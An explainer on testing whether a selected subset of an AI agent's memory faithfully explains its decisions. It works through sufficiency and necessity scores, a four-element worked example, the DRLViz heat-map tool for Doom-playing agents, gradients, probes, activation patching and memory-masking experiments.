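# Whether a subset of an agent's memory faithfully explains its decisions

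## What does it mean for part of a memory to explain a decision?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation of its surroundings and picks an action until its task ends. Some agents need only the latest observation. A chess program, for example, sees the whole board, and the position almost always contains everything that matters for the next move. But to a robot with one forward-facing camera, two corridors can look identical, and which one leads back to the charger depends on turns the robot took a minute ago. Such an agent has to keep information about the past, and this information is its memory. When the robot takes the wrong corridor, the people who built it will want to know what in its memory led to that choice.

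An agent's memory can hold hundreds of numbers or thousands of written records, which is too much to read. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a decision by picking out a small part of the memory. To check such an explanation, we first have to decide what the part must do to count as one, and there is more than one reasonable answer.

### Two forms of memory

The usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only an observation that depends on the environment's true state. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) traces the need for memory to state aliasing, where different states produce the same observation. An agent that acts on the latest observation alone must treat aliased states alike, so if they require different actions, it gets at least one of them wrong. The best action depends on the whole history of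 observations and actions. In principle, an agent can compress that history into a belief, which is a probability for each possible true state. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that computing the belief exactly takes too much computation in practice. Agents therefore learn a rougher summary of the history.

In a recurrent network the summary is a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which the network rewrites at every step:

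$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid h_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $f$ is the learned update, and $\pi$ is the policy, which assigns each action a probability based on $h_t$ alone. The vector $h_t$ is the agent's recurrent memory, and a memory element is one number in it, followed over time. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) examines a Doom-playing agent with 128 of these elements, each between −1 and 1. The observation affects the action only through $h_t$, so $h_t$ mixes information about the present with information about the past, and erasing an element may also erase some of what the agent currently sees.

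Language model agents usually keep their memory outside the network. The model itself retains nothing from one call to the next, so the agent writes records of past episodes, or notes about them, to a store and looks some of them up when it has to act. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of these systems, write this as

$$m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

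where $M$ is the stored memory, $m_t$ is the handful of entries retrieved for this step, $I$ is a fixed set of instructions, and the tilde means that the agent draws its action at random according to the probabilities. The observation now has its own place in the formula, so taking out an entry leaves the present view intact. The complication is that "the whole memory" can mean $M$ or $m_t$. If an experimenter deletes an entry from $M$ and runs the retrieval again, the next-best entry may move up into the gap. Deleting the same entry from $m_t$ leaves the gap open. Those are different experiments and they can give different answers.

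### Faithful and plausible explanations

A memory element can seem to explain an action that does not depend on it. For example, an element's value might rise whenever a medical kit comes into view, and the agent might then walk towards the kit, even though the element has no effect on that action.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for evaluating explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision. Neither property guarantees the other. They argue that human judges can't test faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations wouldn't need them. They also argue that a useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's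 answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

An explanation smaller than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong on some input, and a single counterexample refutes a claim of perfect faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is. We can measure this for a subset of a memory by keeping only that subset, or removing it, and checking how much the decision changes.

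### The tests

Call the set of elements that a method offers as its explanation the selected subset, $S$. To try it out, an experimenter builds a mask $z_S$, a vector as long as $h_t$ with ones at the elements in $S$ and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying $h_t$ by the mask element by element, $z_S \odot h_t$, keeps $S$ and sets the rest to zero (which is itself an intervention with problems of its own). Multiplying by $1 - z_S$ removes $S$ and keeps the rest. Write $a(h)$ for the most probable action given memory $h$. Then at step $t$

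$$S \text{ is sufficient if } a(z_S \odot h_t) = a(h_t)$$

$$S \text{ is necessary if } a((1 - z_S) \odot h_t) \neq a(h_t)$$

Tests on a stored memory work the same way. The experimenter gives the model either only the entries in $S$ or all the retrieved entries except those in $S$, and compares the most probable action with the one under the full $m_t$. Comparing single random draws would be unreliable, because two runs on the same memory can differ by chance. Each of these tests is a counterfactual replay, which repeats the decision with one part of the memory removed or altered and everything else held fixed.

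A yes or no throws away a lot, and DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, use graded versions. Their parts are words in a document, but the formulas carry over. With $a^*$ for the action under full memory,

$$\text{sufficiency score} = \pi(a^* \mid h_t) - \pi(a^* \mid z_S \odot h_t)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness score} = \pi(a^* \mid h_t) - \pi(a^* \mid (1 - z_S) \odot h_t)$$

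The names of these scores can be misleading. A good explanation has a *low* sufficiency score, because keeping only $S$ should have little effect on the decision, and a *high* comprehensiveness score, which is the graded counterpart of necessity.

*ERASER* also includes words that human readers marked as evidence, so one can compare plausibility with these scores on a single model. On film reviews, at least, the highlights that looked more sensible to people had less effect on the network's prediction. Ranking words by the network's attention weights matched the human marks best, scoring 0.417 on a measure where a random ranking scores 0.259. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered inputs, scored only 0.280. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest hurt the prediction more, with a comprehensiveness score of 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. The sufficiency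 scores were nearly equal.

All of this concerns one decision at a time. Over a run of $T$ steps, the action agreement of a subset is the share of steps at which the reduced memory gives the same action as the full one:

$$A(S) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[a(z_S \odot h_t) = a(h_t)\right]$$

This is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg describe under the name fidelity, the accuracy with which an explanation that can itself make decisions mimics the original model's. Task performance is a different quantity. Let the agent act on the masked memory from start to finish, record the total reward $R_i(S)$ in each of $N$ episodes, and average:

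$$J(S) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(S)$$

$J$ does not measure whether the agent acts as it would have with its full memory. Two routes around a wall can take equally long, so $J$ may stay the same even when many individual decisions change. $J$ can also drop when very few decisions change. If 5 actions in 500 steps change, agreement is 99%, but one of those 5 might make the agent fall off a ledge.

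The two also differ in the memory they use. Agreement, as defined here, uses the vectors $h_t$ from a run with full memory, so the elements that survive the mask were updated at every earlier step with the erased ones still available. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the subset could have been updated correctly without them.

Agreement also has a more serious, logical limit. Jacovi and Goldberg find that such comparisons rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and they leave open whether this assumption holds. Different decisions count against a subset as an explanation, but a subset may yield the same decisions for different reasons, as an example with only four numbers can show.

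### An example with four memory elements

Take an agent at a junction with recurrent memory $h = (0.9, -0.8, 0.5, 0.5)$. It computes a score for left over right,

$$s = 0.1 h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2 + 2 h_3 + 2 h_4 - 0.5$$

and goes left with probability $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, taking whichever direction is more probable. With the full memory, $s = 0.09 + 0 + 1 + 1 - 0.5 = 1.59$. The probability of left is 0.83, and the agent goes left.

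| Elements kept | Score | Probability of left | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.59 | 0.83 | left |
| 1, 2 | −0.41 | 0.40 | right |
| 3, 4 | 1.50 | 0.82 | left |
| 3 alone (or 4 alone) | 0.50 | 0.62 | left |
| all but 3 (or all but 4) | 0.59 | 0.64 | left |
| none | −0.50 | 0.38 | right |

The two most active elements, 1 and 2, do not explain the decision, because the agent turns right when it has only those two. A strongly active element can have little or no influence on the score. Element 1 is the largest number in the vector but adds only 0.09, and element 2 adds nothing because its weight is zero.

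Elements 3 and 4 together pass both tests. Keeping only them preserves the turn (a sufficiency score of 0.01), and removing them reverses it (a comprehensiveness score of 0.43). Each element alone is enough to send the agent left, but the agent still goes left if only one is removed, so a subset can be sufficient without being necessary. The action can also stay the same while its probability falls, here from 0.83 to 0.62, and neither the yes-or-no test nor action agreement would detect that drop.

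With its memory wiped, this agent turns right (last row of the table) because of the −0.5 at the end of the formula. So at any junction where it turns right with full memory, the *empty* subset passes the sufficiency test. A finding of sufficiency therefore means little until we compare it with what the agent does with no memory.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses that baseline to define necessity. A subset is necessary if removing it brings the prediction close to what it would be with none of the features known. This requires more than a changed decision. If we use the agent's score as the prediction and replace unknown elements with zeros, removing elements 3 and 4 leaves the score at −0.41, only 0.09 from the baseline, while removing element 3 alone leaves it 1.09 away.

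### When the tests disagree

Elements 3 and 4 raise an old problem in philosophy called overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, retells the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so by a test that removes one cause at a time, neither rock counts as a cause. Mueller argues that experiments on neural networks systematically miss redundant parts for this reason, and that redundancy in networks is very common, though he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated the exact two-rocks case in a large language model.

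Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the same point with logic gates. If an output needs A *or* B, restoring either one to a broken network repairs the behaviour, but removing only one from a working network has no effect. If it needs A *and* B, removing either one does damage, but restoring only one repairs nothing. They also describe backup components in real language models, which are normally inactive but take over when the main component is removed. The main component then looks less important than it was, though the backup usually makes up for only part of the loss.

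The obvious remedy is to remove sets of elements rather than single ones, but the number of sets quickly becomes too large to test them all. A memory of 128 elements has 8,128 pairs and more than $10^{38}$ subsets. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proposes finding a small subset that scores well on a weighted average of the two criteria. In the example, this would select elements 3 and 4 together rather than either one alone.

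Averaging still requires a choice of weights, which can matter more than it does for the four-element agent. That agent's elements contribute additively, so a subset that does better on one graded score never does worse on the other. When elements interact, the two scores can rank subsets differently. Suppose the probability of an action starts at 0.1, rises by 0.4 if A or B is present, and rises by another 0.4 if C and D are both present, so that the full memory gives 0.9. A is the better explanation by sufficiency, because keeping only A gives 0.5 while keeping only C gives 0.1. But C is better by comprehensiveness, because removing C lowers the probability to 0.5 while removing A leaves it at 0.9.

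Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals between the two scores are possible, and they attribute them to the scores measuring different things. A subset offered as an explanation can be read as "the decision depended on these" or "these were enough for the decision", and it can be faithful under one reading and unfaithful under the other. Whoever offers part of a memory as an explanation therefore has to state which reading they mean before anyone can test it.

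## How are elements of a recurrent memory linked to a decision?

There are too many subsets to test them all, so researchers need a more efficient way to find candidates worth testing. One early method was to visualize the memory and have an expert look for patterns in it.

### The memory as a heat map

Jaunet and colleagues built DRLViz in 2019 for agents that play in ViZDoom, a simulator based on the 1990s video game Doom. The agent in their examples must survive for 525 steps. Its health falls by 8 points every 8 steps, a health pack restores 20, and a poison vial removes 30. At each step, three convolutional layers extract visual features from a colour image of 112 by 64 pixels. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, combines those features with the previous memory vector, using learned gates to set how much of the old memory to keep. A last layer turns the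 new vector into a probability for each move, such as forward, left, or both at once, and the trained agent takes the most probable one. This agent has 512 memory elements, and the 128-element agent appears in a later study with outside experts.

DRLViz displays the agent's memory from recorded episodes as a grid, with one row per memory element and one column per time step. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange, and values near zero are grey. The analyst selects an interval, either on the timeline or by circling a stretch of the agent's path on a map, and reorders the rows by one of several rules. She then drags a strip of game events (a health pack comes into view, the agent picks up a vial) over the rows and looks for rows that change colour when those events occur. The few rows that match are the selected subset, and she can load other episodes to check whether the match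 holds there.

Four of the reordering rules are simple formulas. In them, $h_{t,i}$ is the value of element $i$ at step $t$, $n$ is the number of steps, and $I$ is a chosen interval of $k$ steps.

| Rule | Score of element $i$ | Rows that come out on top |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | $\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lvert h_{t,i} \rvert$ | far from zero for much of the time |
| Change | $\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} \lvert h_{t,i} - h_{t+1,i} \rvert$ | moving the most from step to step |
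| Stable | $1/\text{Change}$ | moving the least |
| Similar | $\left\lvert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_{t,i} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in I} h_{t,i} \right\rvert$ | different on average during the interval |

Each rule can misrank elements. Activation ranks an element highly if it stays near 1, even though a constant can't distinguish one situation from another, and gives a low rank to an element that is active only briefly at the moment of choice. Change gives a low score to an element that stores a single fact. An element that flips once from −1 to 1 in 525 steps scores 2, while one that jitters by 0.1 at every step scores 52.4. Stable ranks the fact-storing element higher, but still below every element that never changes. Similar, which despite its name finds rows that differ, compares averages, so it can miss an element that is −1 on left turns and 1 on right turns if the interval contains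 equal numbers of each.

A larger problem is that none of the four formulas includes the action, so the analyst has to link rows to decisions entirely by eye. Jaunet and colleagues describe the rows with the highest activation as those most involved in decisions, but for the four-element junction agent this rule would pick the wrong pair, elements 1 and 2.

### What the analysts saw

During one interval, the agent had three health packs in view, all reachable within eight steps, but turned left towards packs it couldn't see. Reordering that interval with Similar brought up two rows that changed colour with the agent's turns. One was blue on left turns and orange on right turns, and the other was the reverse. The analyst inferred that some elements may be tied directly to actions.

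That may be right, but matching by eye among 512 rows produces false hits. Suppose the agent turns five times in an interval and a row's colour at each turn is a coin toss. The row matches all five turns with probability 1/32, so about 16 of the 512 rows would match by chance, and another 16 would match with the colours reversed. Real memory elements aren't coin tosses, but a match in one short interval is still weak evidence. Even a genuine match doesn't show that the row's activity caused the turns, because turning changes what the agent sees and therefore its memory.

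Another row was light orange for most of an episode, turned blue when the agent picked up poison vials, and then gradually returned through grey to orange. The analyst interpreted it as the agent's record of its own health, which would be notable because the network never receives the health value. The row did not change when the agent picked up the second-to-last vial before dying. The analyst thought this was because the vial had gone out of view before contact and the agent had treated it as dodged. The row could also be a fading trace of the last vial the network detected. This fits about as well, because the row recovered gradually, while health in this game returns only in jumps of 20, when the agent collects a pack.

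The three outside experts worked with the 128-element agent on a harder task, in which it had to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue "soul-sphere" in that order and died if it made a mistake. Each expert had a ten-minute demonstration before a session with DRLViz. Expert 1 was less of an outsider than that label suggests, since he had built the agent and the task and had helped design the tool. He found two rows that turned blue four steps before the agent picked up the health pack and stayed blue to the end. He called them flags, elements that store a yes or a no, and took them to mean that the agent had collected the pack and should now look for the soul-sphere. The four-step lead doesn't fit that reading well, because the agent hadn't collected the pack yet when the rows turned blue. Expert 2 found a row that was active from the first sight of the health pack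 until the agent collected it, regardless of what else the agent had collected, and read it as "health pack seen".

Expert 3's flag is the most instructive because he kept checking it. Using Stable, he found a row that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange for the rest of the episode, which suggested the label "green armour seen". In a second episode, the same row was grey at the start. He replayed both and saw that the first began with the red armour in view and the second with no armour in view. In a third episode, the green armour was visible from the start and the row was orange throughout. He concluded that the element encodes whether the agent has seen an armour, rather than the green one in particular. Because the row stayed orange after the agent had collected the green armour and still had the red one in view, he added that the element also records the collection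 of the green armour.

Expert 3's observations also fit a different label with three values: grey for no armour, blue for red armour only, and orange once green armour has appeared. Three episodes can't settle which label is right, but they do show how good a wrong label can look. "Green armour seen" fitted the first episode perfectly and would have been recorded as a finding if he had stopped there.

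The selected subset is produced by narrowing the memory to a few rows. All three experts found this step unintuitive and had difficulty doing it without losing sight of the rows they cared about. Expert 2 also had trouble understanding the reordering rules. Jaunet and colleagues present the results as hypotheses about the memory that further work must validate, and they began that work by running an agent on only its selected elements.

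### Following the gradient

Researchers can also change an element slightly instead of watching it. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, a 2017 paper on game-playing networks, had already done this to a whole memory by shrinking the vector by 1% and measuring how much the action probabilities changed. In Pong and Breakout, the memory seemed to matter most just before the ball reached the paddle. The paper calls this result preliminary. That caution is warranted because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

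The gradient does the same for each element separately, with an infinitely small nudge. For the chosen action $a^*$ it is

$$g_{t,i} = \frac{\partial \pi(a^* \mid h_t)}{\partial h_{t,i}}$$

At the junction, the four-element agent's gradients are 0.014, 0, 0.28 and 0.28. Elements 3 and 4 correctly rank highest.

Jaunet and colleagues use the values as the network produced them because a positive and a negative value of the same element may mean different things and lead to different decisions. This is a fair objection to measures that discard the sign, but a gradient has a sign too, and multiplying it by the element's value estimates how much that element pushed for or against the action. An exact answer was also possible for their agent, because one layer maps the memory to the action scores. The left score minus the right score is therefore a weighted sum of memory elements plus a constant,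 as in the junction example, and multiplying each element by its weight gives its contribution to the current choice. Raw activations are a reasonable place to look for what an element represents, but they are a poor guide to how it affects the decision.

The weighted sum can also miss an element that holds a fact for fifty steps without affecting any action, then changes other elements when the fact becomes relevant. To detect that element's influence, we have to carry the gradient back from the later action through every memory update in between. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. For example, a gate inside the network might open as a flag rises past zero and be fully open at 0.5. If the flag is at 1, nudging it does nothing, but flipping it to −1 would close the gate. Gradients are therefore most likely to understate the influence of flags like those the experts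 described.

### From the memory back to what the agent saw

Carrying the gradient back further, past the memory to the images that went into it, gives a ranking of past observations. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, do this for agents with seven kinds of memory on ten small video games. Let $Q_n(a)$ be the agent's estimate, at step $n$, of the future reward from action $a$. The share of influence that belongs to the observation at step $t$ is

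$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q_n(a) \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q_n(a) \rVert_1}$$

where the double bars add up the absolute gradients over all pixels. Averaged over many episodes, with time rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this becomes what they call the recall density.

Each game has one version that hides part of the state and one that shows all of it. The second is useful because we know the right answer. The past should have no influence, since the current screen contains everything. But Wang and colleagues found that the first two thirds of an episode significantly influenced the estimates in every game, even though the network had a connection that let it bypass its memory. They call this value smearing.

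To check that the result was not an artifact of the gradients, the researchers also disturbed the past directly. Adding noise to a single earlier frame shifted the agent's estimates and its preferred action, in some cases long afterwards. Shuffling the first few observations of an episode did too. Since every frame was familiar and only the order was new, this effect came through the memory and not through the layers that process images. The earlier observations therefore influenced the agent even though they were useless to the task. A faithful explanation would have to include them, but an analyst who looks for memories that make sense, as the DRLViz experts did, would pass over them.

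Some newer recurrent networks allow an exact split where a GRU allows only a gradient. In a selective state-space model the memory update has the form $h_t = k_t \odot h_{t-1} + b_t$, where $k_t$ sets how much of each element to keep and $b_t$ is what the current input writes. Both depend on the input but not on the layer's own earlier memory. Unrolling the update gives

$$h_n = \sum_{s=1}^{n} \left( \prod_{r=s+1}^{n} k_r \right) \odot b_s$$

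with one term per input. If an element keeps half its value at each step and three inputs write 0.8, 0 and 0.4, it ends at 0.6, of which 0.2 comes from the first input and 0.4 from the third. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, build an explanation method for video classifiers on this identity.

The split is exact only within a layer, and the step from there to the final output is approximate. Also, because the $k_r$ are held fixed, an input gets no credit for making the network forget something, even though forgetting can matter as much as remembering for an agent.

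Trędowicz and colleagues tested their ranking by adding and removing the top-ranked parts of a video and tracking the prediction. With the small version of the classifier, their method ranked frames better than MambaLRP, an existing method that passes relevance backwards through the network, on two of three datasets (0.298 against 0.253 on instructional videos). MambaLRP did better on all three at ranking regions within frames. They also found a bias towards the frame that enters the memory last. These classifiers scan each clip backwards as well as forwards, and the backward scan ends with the first frame, just before the classifier reads the memory. MambaLRP ranked that frame most important in 67% of clips from one dataset, against 28% for the new method and about 6% by chance. An agent reads its memory right after its latest observation, so a similar bias would presumably overrate that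 observation.

Measuring influence only on the final memory vector is a related mistake. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) points out that early inputs then seem to have no influence, because their trace has decayed by the end, even though they may have affected many outputs along the way. The paper instead adds up an input's influence over all later outputs. For an agent, this means measuring an observation's influence on every action that followed it. Observations may rank quite differently for a single decision than for the whole episode.

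### Reading facts out with a probe

These rankings don't show what an element stands for. A probe can help: it is a small separate model that learns to predict a known fact from the memory vector and is tested on episodes it wasn't trained on. This is a more disciplined version of what Expert 3 did by replaying episodes. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, probed agents that search simulated rooms for an object or a given point. They replayed routes that people had walked, with deliberate collisions and detours, because well-trained agents make too few mistakes to learn from. At each step they recorded the agent's GRU elements and facts from the simulator, such as whether the target was visible or whether the agent had been there before, and then trained decision trees to predict each fact from the elements.

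They ran the same procedure on untrained networks as a control. Even a random recurrent network retains some information about its input, so a probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing.

The researchers used SHAP to find which elements hold a fact. SHAP adds an element to many different subsets of the others and averages how much the probe's prediction changes. Information about the target was concentrated in 50 of 512 elements for the object-seeking agents, and in only 5 of 512 for those heading to a point. One element was negative when the target was about three metres away and positive when it was one metre away.

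But SHAP here measures how much an element contributes to the *probe*, and the agent's policy may not use an element that is very informative to the probe. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore also switched elements off. They report that removing 10% of them left performance unchanged and that masking certain single elements had dramatic effects on behaviour. Expert 3 could have used a probe to check quickly whether his element tracked green armour or any armour, but not whether the agent used that information to decide where to go.

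### Swapping values between episodes

An experimenter can test directly whether a decision uses an element by applying activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe, to the recurrent memory. The experimenter chooses two moments from different episodes at which the agent sees much the same thing but has a different past and acts differently. They then copy element $i$ from the first memory vector into the second, leave everything else unchanged, and recompute the action. If the agent now acts at the second moment as it did at the first, element $i$ carried the relevant part of the difference between the two memories.

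Suppose the junction agent has $h = (0.9, -0.8, -0.5, -0.5)$ in a second episode. Its score is −2.41 and it turns right. Copying in element 3 from the first episode, where its value was 0.5, raises the score to −0.41, and the agent still turns right. Copying in both elements 3 and 4 raises the score to 1.59, and the agent turns left. As with removal, swapping one element at a time can miss a fact that is stored jointly in several elements.

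The obvious test of the armour element would be to copy in the orange value when the agent has seen only the red armour, and check whether it now heads for the red armour. The expert sessions included no such test. Setting the element to zero would be a worse test, because the element was grey, or near zero, when no armour had come into view, so zeroing it might write a false memory instead of removing a true one. A swapped value is at least one that the network has produced itself, although it may be combined with other values that it never occurs with.

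Experimenters can also use a probe to find a pattern in the memory, then add that pattern to the memory and see whether the agent's behavior changes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a recurrent agent in a box-pushing puzzle. Its probes identified directions in the memory (patterns across many elements) that indicate the agent's planned path over each square. Adding those directions to the memory caused the agent to plan and follow a longer route where it would otherwise have taken a short one. This is much stronger evidence of a link to the decision than the probe alone, because it shows that the policy responds to the pattern.

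The measured effect of a swap can depend on how long the experimenter waits before checking. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents on mazes and video games and let them repeat the same task without resetting their memory. The memory settled into a stable loop and soon returned to it after being disturbed. In such an agent, a swap could change the next action and leave no trace a little later. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that one noisy frame affected decisions far into the future. The two results may be compatible, since the first concerns agents that had settled into a routine and the second concerns input unlike anything in training. Still, a swap that changes nothing at one step may change a later one, and an experimenter who checks only the end of the episode may miss an effect that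 has already faded.

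## Does the agent behave the same on the selected elements alone?

An experimenter can test whether a few elements can replace the whole memory by erasing all the others and letting the agent play entire games that way, whereas swapping a value changes the memory at one moment. Jaunet and colleagues ran this erasure test in the first version of the DRLViz paper, from September 2019.

### Playing Doom on 12 memory elements

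The game was the survival task described earlier, which ViZDoom calls "health gathering supreme", and the agent was the one with 512 memory elements. A mask erased the unwanted elements before each decision, and the researchers did not retrain the network. They ran 100 episodes with the full memory, 100 with only the 256 most active elements, and 100 with only 12 elements that analysts had picked out by hand in DRLViz. These are the averages:

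| Elements kept | Steps survived | Health packs | Poison vials | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (full memory) | 503.98 | 37.56 | 4.28 | 81.47 |
| 256 most active | 493.92 | 37.88 | 4.66 | 81.61 |
| 12 picked by analysts | 462.27 | 34.38 | 4.91 | 78.04 |

With only the 12 selected elements of its 512-element memory (2.3%), the agent survived about 92% as long as it did with full memory. Despite the shorter survival, it took about 15% more poison in total, and 25% more per step survived. It collected health packs at almost the same rate (7.44 per 100 steps, against 7.45 with full memory). So losing the other 500 elements hurt the agent's ability to avoid poison more than its ability to find health packs.

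Survival time is a lenient measure here because the game stops at 525 steps even if the agent is playing well. On average, the agent fell 21 steps short of that limit with full memory, 31 with half the memory, and 63 with 12 elements. With 12 elements, it therefore survived 92% as long as with full memory but lost three times as many steps to early death. Lost steps are probably the better measure of how much the mask hurt performance, since a perfect player would lose none.

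The May 2020 version reports only the full and half conditions. *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics*, Jaunet's doctoral thesis (2022), repeats the figures for both. From these results, Jaunet and colleagues hypothesize that the agent has at least 256 elements it doesn't need. The test was gentle, though, because the erased elements were the half closest to zero, so setting them to zero changed them least. Even so, when Jaunet replayed the half-memory episodes, the agent's actions seemed a bit more erratic, which he offers as a possible reason for the extra poison.

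### What happens to the mask at the next step

Applying a mask "before each decision" can mean two different experiments. The mask may affect only what the policy reads:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid z_S \odot h_t)$$

Or the masked vector may also go into the next update:

$$\tilde h_t = z_S \odot f(\tilde h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid \tilde h_t)$$

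If only the policy's reading is masked, the 500 erased elements still help compute the next values of the 12, so the agent keeps its whole memory. Good survival would then be little evidence that the 12 elements can hold the information by themselves. It also wouldn't be very surprising, because the agent acts only on five weighted sums of the memory, one per move, computed by the network's last layer. Twelve well-chosen numbers might approximate those sums quite well.

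If the mask carries over from one step to the next, the 12 elements can be updated only from the current image and their own earlier values, which would make surviving for 462 steps a much stronger result.

The published descriptions don't make clear which experiment this was. In *Transparency and Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of his doctoral work, Jaunet writes that the mask acts on the memory before every decision and that erased elements therefore stay at zero throughout the episode. This suggests that the zeros carry over, but the same words could also describe a fresh mask at every step. Jaunet and colleagues also published a script for making such reductions, but its instructions explain only that the user chooses the order of the elements and how many to keep.

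In both cases, the 12 elements encode what the agent currently sees as well as what it remembers. So the survival figures may mostly show that 12 numbers are enough to encode that a pack lies ahead and slightly to the left.

### Surviving by different decisions

The agent with 12 elements played differently than before. In the first version of the paper, Jaunet and colleagues report that its decision ambiguity was constantly high and that it ran in circles and hit walls. In the later version, they describe circling and bumping into walls as mistakes that an agent could have avoided with its full memory. The table has no column for these mistakes.

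Decision ambiguity is $1 - V$, where $V$ is the variance of the action probabilities. With five moves, it ranges from 0.84, when the agent is certain of one move, to 1, when all five are equally likely. High ambiguity means several moves were nearly tied, so a small disturbance could change which one was most likely.

The agent may still have made the same choice. Each move's score is a sum over memory elements, so dropping 500 of the 512 terms tends to pull the scores together even where their order stays the same. The same happened to the junction agent with only element 3 left. The circles and collisions are better evidence that decisions changed, because they consist of actions.

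An agent that runs into walls can live nearly as long as one that doesn't, largely because this game leaves a lot of room for error. Over a full episode, the steady drain takes about 520 health points and 4.28 vials take another 128. An agent that starts with 100 points needs about 28 packs, at 20 points each, to reach the end. With full memory, the agent collected 37.56, nearly ten more than it needed. Health can't rise above 100, so it wasted much of the surplus. At its average health of 81.47, a single pack would take it past the maximum.

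The agent could therefore have missed a quarter of its packs and survived, as long as the misses weren't all in a row. With 12 elements, it needed slightly more packs because of the extra poison, and it still collected 34.38.

Many single choices therefore barely affect the outcome. An agent that stays against a wall for ten steps loses about ten health points, half of what a pack restores. It gains the same 20 points whether it turns left towards one pack or right towards another. A changed decision shortens the agent's life mainly when it leads to touching vials or going a long time without a pack. Survival time could therefore fall by 8% whether the agent acts differently at a few steps in a hundred or at most of them.

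### What the test did not compare

Measuring action agreement would have distinguished these two possibilities and required little computation. The recorded episodes that DRLViz loads contain the memory vector and action probabilities for every step, according to Jaunet and colleagues' instructions for their code. Someone with the trained network could mask the recorded vectors, pass them through the last layer, and count how often the most probable action stays the same.

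That count would cover only situations that the full-memory agent reached. After a few different turns, the masked agent may get stuck in a corner that the full-memory agent never visits. Evaluators should therefore also let the masked agent choose the moves, show the same images to an unmasked copy, and count how often the copy would have moved differently.

The 12-element result also has no baseline. If the agent survived for 450 steps on 12 elements drawn at random, the analysts' selection would have contributed almost nothing, and it would be a mistake to call their 12 elements the explanation. This is plausible because the experts who used DRLViz noticed rows that seemed to duplicate each other. We also can't attribute the drop from 494 steps to 462 simply to having fewer elements, because a formula selected the 256 elements and people selected the 12.

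An agent with no memory at all would be an even more useful comparison, but erasing all 512 elements before each decision is the wrong way to make one. That would remove the current image too, and the agent would repeat one move forever. If the move happened to be a turn, it would spin on the spot and die after 104 steps. A fairer version resets the memory before each update instead of after it:

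$$h_t = f(0, o_t)$$

This agent has no memory and acts only on what it currently sees. If it also survived for about 460 steps, the 12 elements would explain how the agent reacts to what is in view, and the game would be poorly suited to studying memory. This is a real possibility because packs and vials are visible when the agent has to choose between them. Jaunet and colleagues describe the game as easier than the four-item task the outside experts studied.

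The table gives averages without any measure of spread, which matters most when comparing full and half memory. The two differ by 10 steps per episode, or about 1,000 steps over 100 episodes, and four extra deaths halfway through an episode would be enough to produce that gap. The half-memory agent also collected slightly more packs and was slightly healthier than the full-memory agent, which is hard to explain as a benefit of losing memory and looks like chance. The gap for the 12-element agent is equivalent to about 16 such deaths, so chance is a less likely explanation there. According to Jaunet, the full and half conditions used the same 100 episodes, so comparing them episode by episode would have shown whether the mask hurt performance consistently or badly in only a few episodes.

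All three conditions test sufficiency. Testing necessity would have required erasing the 12 elements and keeping the other 500. If the agent had survived just as well without the 12, they would be one of several sufficient subsets.

### Erasing a memory by hand

*What if we Reduce the Memory of an Artificial Doom Player?* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) lets readers try such reductions in a web browser. It shows a smaller agent, with 32 memory elements, on the four-item task from the expert sessions, which the agent should complete by the shortest path it can find. Memory has a clearer use here than in the survival game, because the next item to look for depends on which ones the agent has already collected. The reader picks rows of the memory to erase, which turn into black stripes on the heat map, and watches the path the agent takes without them.

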